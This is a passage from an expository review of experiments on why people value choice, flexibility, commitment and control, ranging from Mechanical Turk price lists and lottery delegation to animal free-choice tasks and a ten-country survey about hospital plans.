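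Ahn and Sarver's conditions require that people sometimes choose the options they pay to add to a menu, and that they pay to add any option they would sometimes choose. Dean and McNeill tested both conditions using the session in which every worker had the Flex contract. Among workers who paid to add the low target to High, 37 percent had stopped at 20 sums in that session, compared with 9 percent of the others. Among those who paid to add the high target to Low, 77 percent had done 50 sums, compared with 42 percent of the others. On the second condition, 83 percent of the workers who had stopped at the low target paid to add it, and 71 percent of those who had reached the high target paid to add that target.

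The Flex session came before the price lists, so the check compares workers' payments with what they had just done in that session. Some may have paid for a target partly because they remembered using it.

A more serious problem is that each worker did only one assigned Flex session, so Dean and McNeill had to pool choices across people. Of the 43 workers who preferred flexibility, 12 had stopped at the low target of 20 sums, 28 had reached the high target of 50 and 3 had earned nothing. We would expect this pattern if all 43 had changeable moods and felt like doing 50 sums on about two days in three, but also if 12 of them always stop at 20 and 28 always go on to 50. In the second case, those 40 people each paid for a target they would never use, like the fish-day diner who pays to have meat on the menu. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to watch the same person work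 under Flex many times.

Dean and McNeill also didn't offer a dominated option, such as a target that paid 30 cents for 60 sums alongside the one that paid 40 cents for 50. No worker could have expected to want that target, so paying to add it to the menu would have pointed to a positive *b*, the bonus for having options in the menu-value formula. A worker might have wanted either of the targets they did offer, depending on mood, so workers could have paid to have both because they enjoyed having a choice or because they were unsure which they would want tomorrow.

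### Adding uncertainty on purpose

In a second treatment with 149 other workers, Dean and McNeill varied the uncertainty themselves. The low target stayed at 20 sums for 20 cents. The high target still paid 40 cents, but required 30 sums in an easy version and 70 in a hard one. In a third version, a computerised coin toss set the high target at 30 or 70 sums after the worker chose a contract but before work began.

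A worker might always be willing to do 30 sums for 40 cents, but prefer doing 20 for 20 cents to doing 70 for 40 cents. They would then have no use for the low target in the easy version or the high target in the hard one, and only the coin toss would give them a reason to want both. Among the 61 workers who passed the attention checks, 41 percent strictly preferred the flexible contract in the coin-toss version, compared with 23 percent in the easy version and 16 percent in the hard one.

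A fixed bonus for having two targets would be the same in all three versions, so it can't explain the increase. This is good evidence that uncertainty makes people want flexibility. However, the coin toss creates uncertainty about the job, whereas the main experiment was meant to detect people's uncertainty about their own tastes. The workers who wanted flexibility even without a coin toss may have been unsure of their mood or liked having the choice.

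They might also have feared running out of time on the high target. Dean and McNeill found little sign of this in the main experiment. Workers who had been too slow in at least one session to finish 50 sums were less likely to prefer flexibility than the rest (17 percent against 39 percent), although there were so few slow workers that the difference could be chance.

### Careless answers

Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing jobs quickly, and many of them clicked through the price lists without much thought. Dean and McNeill dropped anyone who switched back and forth within a list, or who turned down a side payment of 50 cents, more than any contract could pay. These rules removed 115 of the 239 workers in the main experiment and 88 of the 149 in the second treatment.

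The screening lowered the main result. Before it, 43 percent of workers showed a preference for flexibility, which implies a rate of about 52 percent among those who were dropped. Careless answers may therefore look like a preference for flexibility. Huynh examines this problem in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, a 2020 thesis supervised by Dean. Random mistakes in answering price lists can inflate the measured preference for flexibility, so Huynh calculated the most that such mistakes could produce and compared it with the results of a laboratory experiment. Subjects showed more preference for flexibility than random mistakes could explain.

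### Paying to remove a temptation

Few of Dean and McNeill's workers wanted fewer options, perhaps because adding three-digit numbers isn't tempting. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, paid subjects to do a tedious attention task and tempted them to give up some of the money to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Before starting, they ranked three menus: work without access to the story, the story for certain, and a free choice between them.

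Toussaert's experiment tests a theory by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which resisting temptation is itself a cost. Each option x has an ordinary value u(x) and a temptation value v(x), and a menu A is worth

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y both run over the options in A. Suppose work has an ordinary value of 10 and no temptation value, while the story has an ordinary value of 4 and a temptation value of 5. Work alone is then worth 10, and the story alone is worth 9 − 5 = 4. With both on the menu the person still works, because 10 beats 9, but the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5. The outcome is the same as with work alone, and the other 5 goes on self-control. In the menu-value formula, *b* is −5.

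Between 23 and 36 percent of subjects, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked the menu with only the work first, the menu with both options second, and the menu with only the story last. People who expect to give in some of the time would rank the menus the same way, so Toussaert also asked subjects what they would do if given the choice. Nearly all of this group expected to resist. A random draw then gave some of them the choice they had wanted to avoid, and only one read the story, compared with more than 20 percent of the other subjects. Subjects who faced the choice also did worse at the task on average, which suggests that resisting took some effort. Only 2.5 percent of subjects gave the ranking that standard theories of impatience predict, which is the ranking of people who expect to give in every time.

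Some people may pay for a smaller menu by mistake. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, note recent evidence that mistakes may account for some of the measured demand for commitment. They plan to test this by asking customers of a food-ordering platform about the same meals twice.

Toussaert's subjects paid to remove one particular option. The same people might enjoy a long menu with nothing tempting on it. The average of *b* across many people and menus could therefore be close to zero even if hardly anyone is indifferent to having options.

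### Menus worth less than their best item

Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, found a broader dislike of choice. They measured how much people valued menus that varied in size and content, and people valued a menu significantly less than their favorite item on it. In an earlier working paper, they describe measuring these values by willingness to accept, the smallest sum a person would take in place of the menu.

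Uncertainty about tastes may explain why someone pays a high price for a menu, but it can't explain why they would value a menu below its best item. Someone who owns the menu can always plan to take that item and ignore the rest. If a diner values a fish dinner at 7 and a choice between fish and meat at 6, uncertainty about which they will want can't account for the difference.

Le Lec and Tarroux offer two explanations. People may fear that they will choose badly from the longer menu and so expect a worse outcome, which would make the loss instrumental. Or they may value the menu as a whole by some rule of thumb, without thinking about what they would pick. For instance, someone who averages the two dishes would value {fish, meat} at 7 and {fish} at 10, even if they know that tomorrow is a fish day. Neither explanation implies that people find choosing unpleasant.

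### Overweighting option value

Dean and McNeill observed what people would pay for flexibility, but not what it ought to have been worth to them. Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024), in *A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice*, estimate both. In the notation used earlier for Fisher's option value, their model is

value of a set = max[E] + γ × (E[max] − max[E])

The weight γ is 1 for someone who counts option value at exactly what it is worth and 0 for someone who ignores it. The diner with two equally likely moods would value the menu {fish, meat} at 7 + 3γ.

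The method has three stages. People first choose between single products knowing which state will occur, which shows how much each product is worth to them in each state. They then choose between single products knowing only the odds, which shows how heavily they weigh each state. Finally, they choose between sets of three products under the same odds. The first two stages determine the rest of the model, so these last choices can be used to estimate γ.

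In all four experiments, US participants recruited online imagined choosing a health plan that covered certain physical therapy clinics. The clinics differed in quality and in distance from home. Participants didn't yet know how many sessions they would need, and both quality and distance matter more to someone who has to go often.

| Sessions the participant might need | Odds | Participants | Estimated γ |
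| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 25 | Even | 398 | 3.9 |
| 1 or 99 | Even | 399 | 6.0 |
| 5 or 25, and clinics also charge an intake fee | Even | 402 | 8.1 |
| 5 or 25 | 10 percent for one, 90 for the other | 798 | 3.9 |

Participants gave option value four to eight times its proper weight. For example, Gorji and colleagues consider a plan with one good but distant clinic, then add a second clinic that is closer but worse and more expensive. They estimate that the first clinic's fee could then rise by $13 before people stopped preferring the larger plan. If people gave option value its proper weight (γ = 1), the fee could rise by only 50 cents.

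However, the amount by which γ exceeds 1 doesn't measure *b*. In the final stage every set had three clinics, so a liking for longer menus would have added the same amount to each set's value and cancelled out. (The $13 is also an extrapolation, because nobody chose between plans of different sizes.) A liking for variety could produce a high γ, because sets with more varied clinics tend to have more option value. So could a shortcut, such as picking the plan that has both the best clinic and the nearest one without working out how likely either is to be useful.

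The experiment with unequal odds suggests that participants did use shortcuts. They gave the outcome with a 10 percent chance a weight of 0.48, almost as if it had a 50 percent chance. For a diner with a 10 percent chance of being in the mood for fish, that error would raise the value of the second dish from 0.6 to about 2.9. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by overvaluing a plan.

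### Asking people what they expect to choose

Payments are easier to interpret if people also say how likely they are to choose each option. Someone who pays for an option they are sure they will never choose can't be paying for a better outcome. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, registered an experiment that collects both kinds of data.

Participants choose how many screens of a dull computer task to do in a week's time, from ten levels between 10 and 100. They then give the percentage chance that they will pick each level when the day comes. After that, they edit two menus. One starts empty, and each level they add after the first costs a penny. The other starts with all ten levels, and each one they remove costs a penny. A week later, they choose again from the full menu and from both edited ones, and the computer determines which choice counts. A comparison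 group isn't asked for the chances, in case the question changes what people do.

The model behind the design assumes that choice has no intrinsic value. Unless temptation is strong, it predicts that people will pay only for levels they might choose. If a participant says they are certain of their choice but still buys several levels, Coutts and Toussaert ask them to explain why in their own words.

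Coutts and Toussaert are aiming for a final sample of 1,000 participants. Their registry entry, last updated in September 2025, lists no results from the full study. In a pilot with 58 participants, 45 percent paid to add levels, 36 percent paid to remove them and 16 percent did both. Those who added levels were less likely than the others to be certain of their later choice (12 percent against 34 percent) and more likely to change their plans during the week (54 percent against 31 percent). Both results fit an instrumental motive.

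Of the 26 people who paid for extra levels, 18 reported some chance of choosing each level on their menu. The other eight gave at least one level no chance. These eight may value options for their own sake, but a penny is a low price, and some may have stated their chances carelessly. In the pilot as a whole, 19 percent of participants gave a positive chance to a level they had just left off their list of possible choices.

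In 100 of 104 removals, by contrast, people paid to remove a level that they gave no chance of choosing, most often 10 or 100 screens. In this small sample, people paid for changes they didn't expect to affect the outcome far more often when shrinking a menu than when extending it. Coutts and Toussaert suggest several possible reasons, including the effort of self-control, guilt, regret and choice overload (the strain of comparing too many options).

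Earlier experiments that followed people's plans over time also found demand for both flexibility and commitment. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) report that changes of plan were widespread and that people demanded flexibility. In *Pre-commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment*, Casari found widespread commitment and took this as a sign that preferences shift as the date approaches, rather than that people are unsure about the future. A change of plan alone is weak evidence for such a shift, because the person may have learned something new. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove that asking people to choose again after they receive new information can rarely rule out consistent preferences, but that inconsistency can be identified where people's preferences can be priced.

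### Gym contracts

Outside the laboratory, firms sell flexibility through refundable tickets, cancellable hotel rooms and contracts that customers can leave at short notice. The best-known study of such contracts is *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), in which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed records from three US health clubs. Members who could cancel each month paid higher fees than those on annual contracts, yet they were more likely to stay enrolled for over a year.

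Suppose a gym charges £40 a month on a one-year contract and £45 a month on a contract that members can cancel monthly. A member on the monthly contract who stays all year pays £60 more for a right they never use, but they may still have chosen well. If they had a one-in-four chance of moving away after three months and would otherwise stay all year, the monthly contract would cost about £439 on average, and the annual one £480. But if only one member in twenty leaves after three months and the rest stay, the monthly contract costs about £520 on average, £40 more than the annual one.

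Several things could explain that £40. Members may overestimate the chance that they will want to leave, or expect to cancel promptly and then put it off. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour explanations like these, in which people are overconfident about their future self-control. Members may also be cautious about committing to a year's fees, or may like knowing that they can leave. The gym's records show the contract and the visits, but not what members expected when they signed. Members choose their own contracts, so monthly members may differ from annual ones in ways that affect how long they stay. A gym could learn more by asking new members how likely they are to cancel and by randomly varying the price of the monthly contract, but it would still have to separate people who enjoy being free to leave from people who are merely cautious.

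## Experiments in which choosing brings no practical gain

Gym members may pay for the right to cancel because they think they might need it. Experimenters can remove such practical reasons by making every outcome equally good. Choosing then has no instrumental value, so anyone who still pays to choose must be paying for something else.

The outcomes have to be equally good for each person, which is hard to arrange. A diner who would rather choose between fish and meat than be served fish may like meat better. Offering two identical plates of fish would avoid this problem but leave hardly any choice to make.

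### Pricing the right to choose

Freundt and colleagues look for two different lotteries that a participant likes equally. Lottery A pays 600 points with a 25 percent chance and 1,600 points with a 75 percent chance. Lottery B pays 600 or X points with equal chance. Lottery A pays 1,350 points on average, so someone who cares only about averages is indifferent when X is 2,100. B is riskier, so a cautious person needs a larger X to like it as much as A. Each participant chooses between A and B ten times, and a computer program picks each new X to give as much information as possible about where the person switches from A to B and how consistently they answer.

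The participant then sees A beside the version of B that the program expects them to like equally. Either they or an anonymous stranger will pick one of the two, and the stranger earns a fixed amount whatever they pick. In ten more questions, the participant can choose personally at a price *p* or delegate for nothing. The price ranges from 600 points down to −600, and a negative price is a bonus for choosing. If U is the worth of either lottery, then

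value of choosing = U + *d* − *p*

value of delegating = U

U cancels, so the participant switches from choosing to delegating when *p* equals *d*, the extra value of deciding for oneself. Someone who cares only about what they receive has a *d* of zero, so they delegate whenever choosing has a positive price and choose whenever it earns a bonus.

In 2021 and 2022, 1,792 people recruited online completed the procedure. Freundt and colleagues excluded 370 who still picked A at the highest X they saw or B at the lowest, because the program couldn't find the X at which they were indifferent between A and B. The table shows the results for the other 1,422 and for two smaller experiments.

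| Who picks if the participant doesn't | Participants | Paid to choose | Indifferent | Paid not to choose | Average payment to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger (online) | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 points |
| A stranger (laboratory) | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 points |
| A coin toss (online) | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 points |

In the main experiment, the average payment was 5.0 percent of lottery A's average payout. Participants who paid to choose gave up an average of 184 points, or 14 percent, and those who paid not to choose gave up 119 points, or 9 percent. The median payment across all participants was only 12 points, so people with a strong wish to choose account for much of the average.

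The online sums were tiny, since 67 points were worth less than seven pence. Freundt and colleagues used higher stakes in the laboratory version with Swiss university students. These students still paid something on average, although the median student paid nothing.

### Could imperfect matching explain the payments?

If the program gets a participant's point of indifference slightly wrong, one lottery is a little better than the other and choosing has some practical value. Suppose X is off by 25 points. B pays X only half the time, so for someone who cares about averages, one lottery is 12.5 points better. A stranger picking at random would get the better lottery half the time, so choosing gains the participant about 6 points. An error of that size is typical, since the median participant's X was, on average, 25 points away from the other values that their answers allowed. Six points is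 small compared with the average payment of 67, but it is half the median payment of 12.

Freundt and colleagues therefore estimate the practical gain for each participant. Ten answers are compatible with a range of attitudes to risk, some more probable than others. For each attitude *r* they work out how far apart the two lotteries would be in value, and then average the gaps by their probability f(*r*):

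expected gain from choosing = Σ f(*r*) × |U(A, *r*) − U(B, *r*)|

Counting the whole gap overstates the gain, because it assumes the stranger always picked the worse lottery. Even so, the gain was at most about 1 percent of A's value for the roughly three-quarters of participants who answered at least moderately consistently. It was large only for the 4 percent whose answers were close to random. The most consistent half of the sample paid 76 points on average, slightly more than the sample as a whole.

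Participants' final choices between the lotteries also suggest that the matching worked. Of the 743 who ended up choosing for themselves, 49.3 percent took A and 50.7 percent took B. Matching errors in both directions could also produce an even split, but then we might expect people with a larger X to favour B, and they did not.

Some participants may have kept the choice because they were still unsure what they wanted, although they had no time limit and could think for as long as they liked before delegating. Errors in matching can only make choosing look more attractive, so they can't explain why over a quarter of participants paid to have a stranger choose.

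Freundt and colleagues found no significant relationship between willingness to pay and any of five standard psychological questionnaire measures, including how far people believe they control their own lives and how much they want such control. On average, men paid more than women, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks also paid more.

### A coin instead of a stranger

Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a coin toss in place of the stranger, and the average payment halved. They suggest that some people dislike having another person decide for them, and so would pay to keep the choice from a stranger but not from a coin. Some participants may also not see the coin as a loss of control, because picking it amounts to choosing a third lottery that mixes A and B.

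Among the 97 most consistent participants in the coin experiment, the average payment was about 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A good part of what the main experiment measured may therefore be a dislike of having someone else decide, rather than enjoyment of choosing. The method can't separate the two, because a payment measures only the difference between choosing and delegating. A *d* of 67 could come from someone who gets 67 points' worth of pleasure from choosing, or from someone who would feel that much annoyance if a stranger chose for them.

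The design also measures this preference only in people who have just had the chance to delegate. Someone who pays to keep the choice when asked might still have been happier if a stranger had picked a lottery for them without asking.

### Earlier measures of control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a less direct method to make outcomes equal. One participant, the principal, could keep the right to select a project and decide how much effort went into it, or delegate that right to another participant, the agent. Effort cost money but made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for delegation to be acceptable, which is the level at which the principal is indifferent between keeping the right and delegating it.

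Later, the principals priced two lotteries with the same payoffs and odds as those two situations, but with no decision to make. Principals who cared only about money should have priced them equally. Instead, they valued the lottery that matched delegation about 17 percent more. They had therefore demanded extra money, in the form of higher effort from the agent, before giving up control. The decision also affected the agent's earnings, so the premium may include a taste for power over others. Freundt and colleagues think their own figure is lower partly because their method isolates a single motive.

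Control can also mean that one's earnings depend on one's own performance. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that their partner would answer another correctly. They had already estimated the chance of each answer being correct. Betting to maximize expected earnings based on those estimates would have meant choosing themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. Overconfidence couldn't account for the difference, because the estimates would already reflect it. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control.

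A 2012 working paper on this experiment reports that a winning bet paid $20 and that participants estimated the chances before they knew there would be any bets. The overall gap was smaller in this version of the analysis (59.9 percent against 56.3), and much of it came from cases where a participant's two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other. In those cases, participants bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, against 53.8 percent for someone who followed the estimates. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, participants almost always picked the likelier bet, so most people in this experiment kept control only when it cost them little in expected winnings.

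People may also have avoided betting on their partner because they knew less about the partner's ability. Owens and colleagues gave some participants the partner's own estimate, and others both that estimate and the partner's score on an earlier quiz. Among those given both, the overall gap almost vanished, but the average premium calculated person by person was higher than before.

Participants chose the bet in both cases, and only the person answering the question differed. A preference for betting on oneself could therefore reflect pride in earning money through one's own efforts, which participants could not do in Freundt's lotteries.

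In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) replaced the other person with an algorithm. On each trial, 50 participants saw two new shapes, one of which was worth £10 or avoided a loss of £10. They had first practised looking for rules that made some shapes better, but there were none, so they could only guess. They could then pick a shape themselves or pay an algorithm to pick, knowing its success rate and fee. For example, paying an algorithm that was right nine times in ten was better than guessing if the fee was £2, but worse if it was £5.

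Delegating to the algorithm was the better option on half of the trials, but participants did so on only about 29 percent. They chose for themselves almost half the time when delegating was better, but delegated only about 5 percent of the time when choosing was better. The results were nearly the same for gains and losses, and the mistakes cost participants about 70 pence per trial on average.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how often they thought they had picked the right shape, and report that overconfidence doesn't explain the result. But they asked only once, at the end of the experiment, and participants may have had hunches about the shapes on individual trials. Freundt's method is less open to this objection because it uses lotteries with known odds instead of a puzzle people might hope to solve.

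### What people want when they keep control

People might keep the right to decide because they want power over others, freedom from interference, or self-reliance. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) compared these motives in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries put an intrinsic value on control, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect.

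Freundt and Herz's survey experiment in nine countries, *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, supports this result. They found a widespread preference for choosing, which was stronger among people who highly valued self-reliance and personal identity. Countries differed starkly, and in this small sample the differences seemed to correlate with how readily a society accepts hierarchy, but not with how individualistic it is.

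In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) measured how much people in six countries value influencing what others receive when they gain nothing else from it, and found that some people do value this power for its own sake. This is compatible with the French and Japanese results, because someone can enjoy power and still have a different reason for keeping a decision about their own earnings.

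### Paying to avoid a choice

When an online shop recommends one product, customers can skip the comparison but are still free to choose something else. Grüner and Rohde (2022), in *The Value of Choice*, tested whether people like this arrangement. Members of a large panel of German residents chose among three lotteries for real money. One group picked from all three. The other first chose between a single preselected lottery and the remaining pair, and anyone who took the pair then picked one of the two.

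Both groups could end up with any of the three lotteries, and the second group saw all of them before deciding anything. People who care only about outcomes should therefore pick each lottery equally often in both groups. But more people took a lottery when it was the preselected one. Grüner and Rohde estimate that participants would, on average, give up money to avoid the further choice. About 41 percent put a positive value on having that choice, and the estimates ranged from −11 to +8 percent of the preselected lottery's payoff.

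The apparent conflict with Freundt and colleagues may arise because the two experiments offered different alternatives to choosing. Freundt's participants gave the decision to a stranger if they didn't make it themselves. In the German experiment, accepting the preselected lottery was still the participant's own decision, so those who accepted it skipped a second step and kept their authority. Both results are consistent with people wanting to be in charge and also wanting fewer decisions to make.

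Comparing the two lotteries in the pair may also have made them less attractive. Grüner and Rohde cite marketing research suggesting that people who compare two products side by side notice the drawbacks of each, which makes a product shown alone look better. But other studies of hypothetical purchases found that brands lost customers when shown alone. Grüner and Rohde used plainly described lotteries to avoid the effects of product descriptions, but participants could still compare the two in the pair. A preference for the single lottery is therefore weak evidence that people find choosing unpleasant.

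Some people pay to leave a decision to chance. Under standard theory, they have no reason to, because a coin toss between two lotteries that someone likes equally is worth as much as either lottery. In 2017, the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva offered participants a coin toss at a price, and 29 percent were willing to pay for it. In a later experiment, the figure was 40 percent. In Freundt's online experiments, 27 and 31 percent paid not to choose, which is close to the 29 percent in 2017.

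Some economists explain this by supposing that people can prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one. In theory people could also dislike mixtures, and anyone who did would pay to choose in Freundt's experiment even if they didn't care who decided. Both tastes can explain payments in the coin version. Neither easily explains why people pay about twice as much to avoid having a stranger choose, since a stranger's pick is as much a mixture as a coin toss is.

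One result in Freundt's data suggests that a taste for mixing partly explains why people pay not to choose. Someone who likes to mix should give varying answers near their point of indifference and so look moderately consistent. Among moderately consistent participants, 34 percent paid not to choose, compared with 22 percent of the most consistent. People who like mixtures could randomize in their heads for free, but this may be difficult.

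### Free-choice tasks in animals and people

The psychologist A. Charles Catania studied the question in pigeons in the 1970s, without lotteries or prices. A pigeon first pecked one of two keys to choose a route. One route led to two lit keys, either of which could deliver food, and the other led to a single lit key. Food came on the same schedule on both routes, yet the birds moderately preferred the route with two keys. Catania and Terje Sagvolden later lit the same number of keys on both routes, but on one route most of the keys could not deliver food. The birds still preferred the route with more working keys.

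Catania suggested an evolutionary explanation. In the wild, a competitor may take one source of food, so an animal that favours places with two sources is more likely to eat. This is option value in the ordinary sense, and pigeons may have evolved a preference for two sources that persists in a laboratory where neither runs out.

In 2014 Bonnie Perdue and colleagues tested capuchin and rhesus monkeys that had to finish several short computer tasks. The monkeys could choose an icon that let them set the order of the tasks or one that had the computer set it. The amount of work was the same either way. With experience, all of them preferred setting the order themselves to having a random one. A monkey might have wanted to do its favourite task first, so in a further test the computer used an order that the monkey had chosen earlier. Some of the monkeys still preferred to choose, though less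 strongly. This test is the closest animal equivalent of Freundt's design, and the weaker result suggests that part of the original preference was instrumental.

People behave similarly. Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado let participants either receive an outcome immediately or make a second choice first. Participants took the route with the extra choice more often, even though the outcome was random and the choice couldn't improve it. Grüner and Rohde point out that people may pick such a route to make a dull experiment more entertaining.

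An animal could learn this preference from past rewards without any taste for choosing. In the usual model of reward learning in the brain, an animal expects a value V from a route, receives a reward *r*, and corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the error:

V ← V + α(*r* − V)

If a route pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, V settles around ½. In 2014 Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank proposed that the brain learns more from a pleasant surprise when it follows a free choice. To take a simple version of this idea, suppose that α is 0.2 for such surprises and 0.1 for everything else. V then settles where its average rise equals its average fall:

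½ × 0.2 × (1 − V) = ½ × 0.1 × V

This gives V = ⅔, so a route with a choice comes to seem a third better than an identical route without one. In their experiment, people favoured freely chosen things only if those things had usually brought a reward. A fixed pleasure in choosing would have made all freely chosen things more attractive.

This explanation has a limit. If both routes pay 1 every time, V settles at 1 for both, whatever the value of α. Yet in 2023 Jérôme Munuera and colleagues found that people preferred to choose even when both routes paid with certainty, and that they gave up some reward to do so. One way to fit such behaviour is to add a bonus *c* to every reward that follows a free choice:

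V ← V + α(*r* + *c* − V)

V then settles at the true average plus *c*, even when the reward is certain. But *c* only restates the preference as a number and doesn't explain where it comes from.

The preference for choice may also come from exploration. An animal that doesn't know which key gives more reward can find out by trying both, which only the route with two keys allows. This may well matter early in an experiment or when rewards change over time, but it can't explain a preference for having a choice once people have learned that the rewards are certain and equal.

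Habit is harder to rule out, because people who can choose usually do better outside the laboratory than people who can't, and a few hundred trials may not be enough to unlearn that. Munuera and colleagues also weakened the link between people's actions and the results. This made people less keen to choose after trials on which the computer had picked for them, which suggests that they value choice partly as a sign of control. In an experiment that lasts an afternoon, researchers can't distinguish an inborn preference for choosing from one learned over a lifetime in which choosing has helped.

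### Deciding and having options

Most of these experiments measure how much people value choosing for themselves, and few measure how much they value having more options. The table shows what each experiment varied.

| Experiment | Does the chooser change? | Does the number of options change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freundt and colleagues | Yes, to a stranger or a coin | No |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Yes, to an algorithm | No |
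| Monkeys and task order | Yes, to a computer | No |
| Grüner and Rohde | No | Yes, but more options mean a further decision |
| Catania's pigeons | No | Yes |

Freundt's participants faced the same two lotteries whether they chose or delegated, so their payments measure *d* but not *b*, the bonus for having options.

The pigeon experiments vary the number of options, but a second key also gives the bird something to decide. In the German experiment, people who wanted two lotteries available likewise had to take the extra step of picking one. Someone who likes options but dislikes deciding could therefore turn down the pair. Ferreira and colleagues address the number of options more directly in their ten-country survey. None of the experiments in the table let participants change their choice afterwards, so they can't show what people would pay for that right.

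## Surveys comparing larger and smaller choice sets

In March 2021, Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people, asking them to judge menus of different sizes on someone else's behalf. The respondents were in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The results came out as a working paper in 2023 and, with further checks, in the *European Economic Review* in 2025.

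Respondents read about Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, who are alike in all respects. Each needs a minor operation followed by four days in hospital, and can go only to the hospitals that his insurance plan covers. The hospitals have equally good doctors, but they differ in the quality of their other staff and in comfort. An independent agency rates both from 1 to 100 percent, so (70, 90) means 70 for staff and 90 for comfort. Respondents compared 15 pairs of plans, each covering one to three hospitals, and answered these questions about every pair:

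- Which man has more freedom of choice?
- Which hospital is best?
- All things considered, which man has the better plan?

### One comparison

In one pair, Mr. Green's plan covers hospitals A (70, 90) and B (71, 89). Mr. Yellow's plan covers the same two and also C, a very bad hospital (20, 30). Under the definition given earlier, a respondent reveals an intrinsic value of freedom by calling one plan both freer and better overall when its best hospital is no better than the other plan's best. The table applies this definition to four possible respondents, who all think A is the best hospital.

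| Who has more freedom? | Who has the better plan? | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mr. Yellow | Mr. Yellow | Reveals intrinsic value |
| Mr. Yellow | Equally good, or Mr. Green | Does not reveal it |
| The same | Any answer | Left out of the count |
| Mr. Green | Mr. Green | Reveals intrinsic value |

The respondent in the bottom row thinks that a terrible hospital makes a plan both less free and worse, and so meets the definition while preferring fewer options. The definition therefore captures the value people put on whatever they call freedom, which need not be the number of options.

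### The main results

On average, respondents called one plan freer but did not think its best hospital was better than the other plan's in about 7 of the 15 comparisons. They called the freer plan better overall in 48 percent of these cases. Among respondents who gave this combination of answers at least once, 85 percent called the freer plan better overall at least once. Among those who at least once thought the freer plan's best hospital was worse, 34 percent still preferred that plan in at least one such case. As shares of the whole sample, these figures are about 82 and 27 percent.

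The 85 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person had many chances to reveal intrinsic value. Someone who answered the last question at random in seven such comparisons would have a 94 percent chance of doing so at least once. The answers were clearly not random, though. When one plan covered only a hospital rated (80, 80) and the other only a hospital rated (60, 60), just 2.5 percent of respondents called the second plan better. The answers to particular comparisons are therefore more informative than the 85 percent figure.

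### Adding a hospital that nobody should want

In one comparison, Mr. Green's plan covers one hospital (80, 75), and Mr. Yellow's plan covers that hospital and another (71, 89). Sixty percent of respondents called Mr. Yellow's plan better. They may have preferred the first hospital themselves but thought Mr. Yellow might care more about comfort. In Kreps's formula, that possibility is another subjective state, and it makes the second hospital useful.

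Hospital C is dominated by A and B because it has worse staff and less comfort than either. Nobody who wants good staff and comfort would pick it, however they weigh the two. If someone still thinks adding C improves the plan, taste uncertainty can't be the reason, but a positive *b* might be. The table shows how all 4,902 respondents answered when one plan had an extra hospital.

| Hospitals in both plans | Extra hospital | Larger plan better | Smaller plan better | Equally good |
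| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (80, 75) | (71, 89), not dominated | 60.0% | 7.8% | 32.2% |
| (70, 90) and (71, 89) | (68, 88), slightly worse | 40.7% | 14.5% | 44.8% |
| (70, 90) and (71, 89) | (60, 60), bad | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.7% |
| (70, 90) and (71, 89) | (20, 30), very bad | 24.6% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| (80, 75) and (95, 95) | (71, 89), far below the best | 25.2% | 10.5% | 64.3% |

Between a quarter and two-fifths of respondents thought that a dominated hospital improved the plan, far more than careless answers would produce. But when the extra hospital was very bad, slightly more people thought that it made the plan worse.

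Ferreira and colleagues report a much higher figure for the very bad hospital, 48.8 percent, because they divide by only the 3,403 respondents who called one plan freer and did not think that plan had a better best hospital. About 1,660 of these respondents also called the freer plan better. But only about 1,206 people in the whole sample called the larger plan better, so at least 450 of the 1,660 must have called the *smaller* plan both freer and better, like the respondent in the bottom row of the earlier table. Among people who thought the very bad hospital added freedom, at most about 45 percent also thought it improved the plan.

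### Trading quality for number

In most of these comparisons, people give the same answer whether they value an extra hospital a great deal or hardly at all. Three other comparisons come closer to measuring how much people would give up for more options, because the larger plan lacks the best hospital. One plan covers a single hospital (81, 92), and the other covers three hospitals that are all worse on both measures.

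When the larger plan's three hospitals were only slightly worse than the single hospital, at (79, 90), (77, 91) and (80, 87), 29 percent of respondents preferred the larger plan and 52 percent the single hospital. When the three were much worse, at (70, 70), (50, 71) and (72, 65), 16 percent preferred the larger plan and 73 percent the single hospital. So a substantial minority would have a patient give up a few points of quality for a choice of three hospitals, but few would have the patient give up ten or twenty.

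### How people rank freedom and overall value

Ferreira and colleagues also compared each person's answers with the predictions of 23 rules for ranking menus. They assumed that a person follows one rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the three possible answers at random. A random pick agrees with the rule a third of the time, so each answer matches the rule with probability 1 − ⅔ε. If *m* of a person's 15 answers match a rule that always makes a definite prediction, the probability of the whole set of answers is

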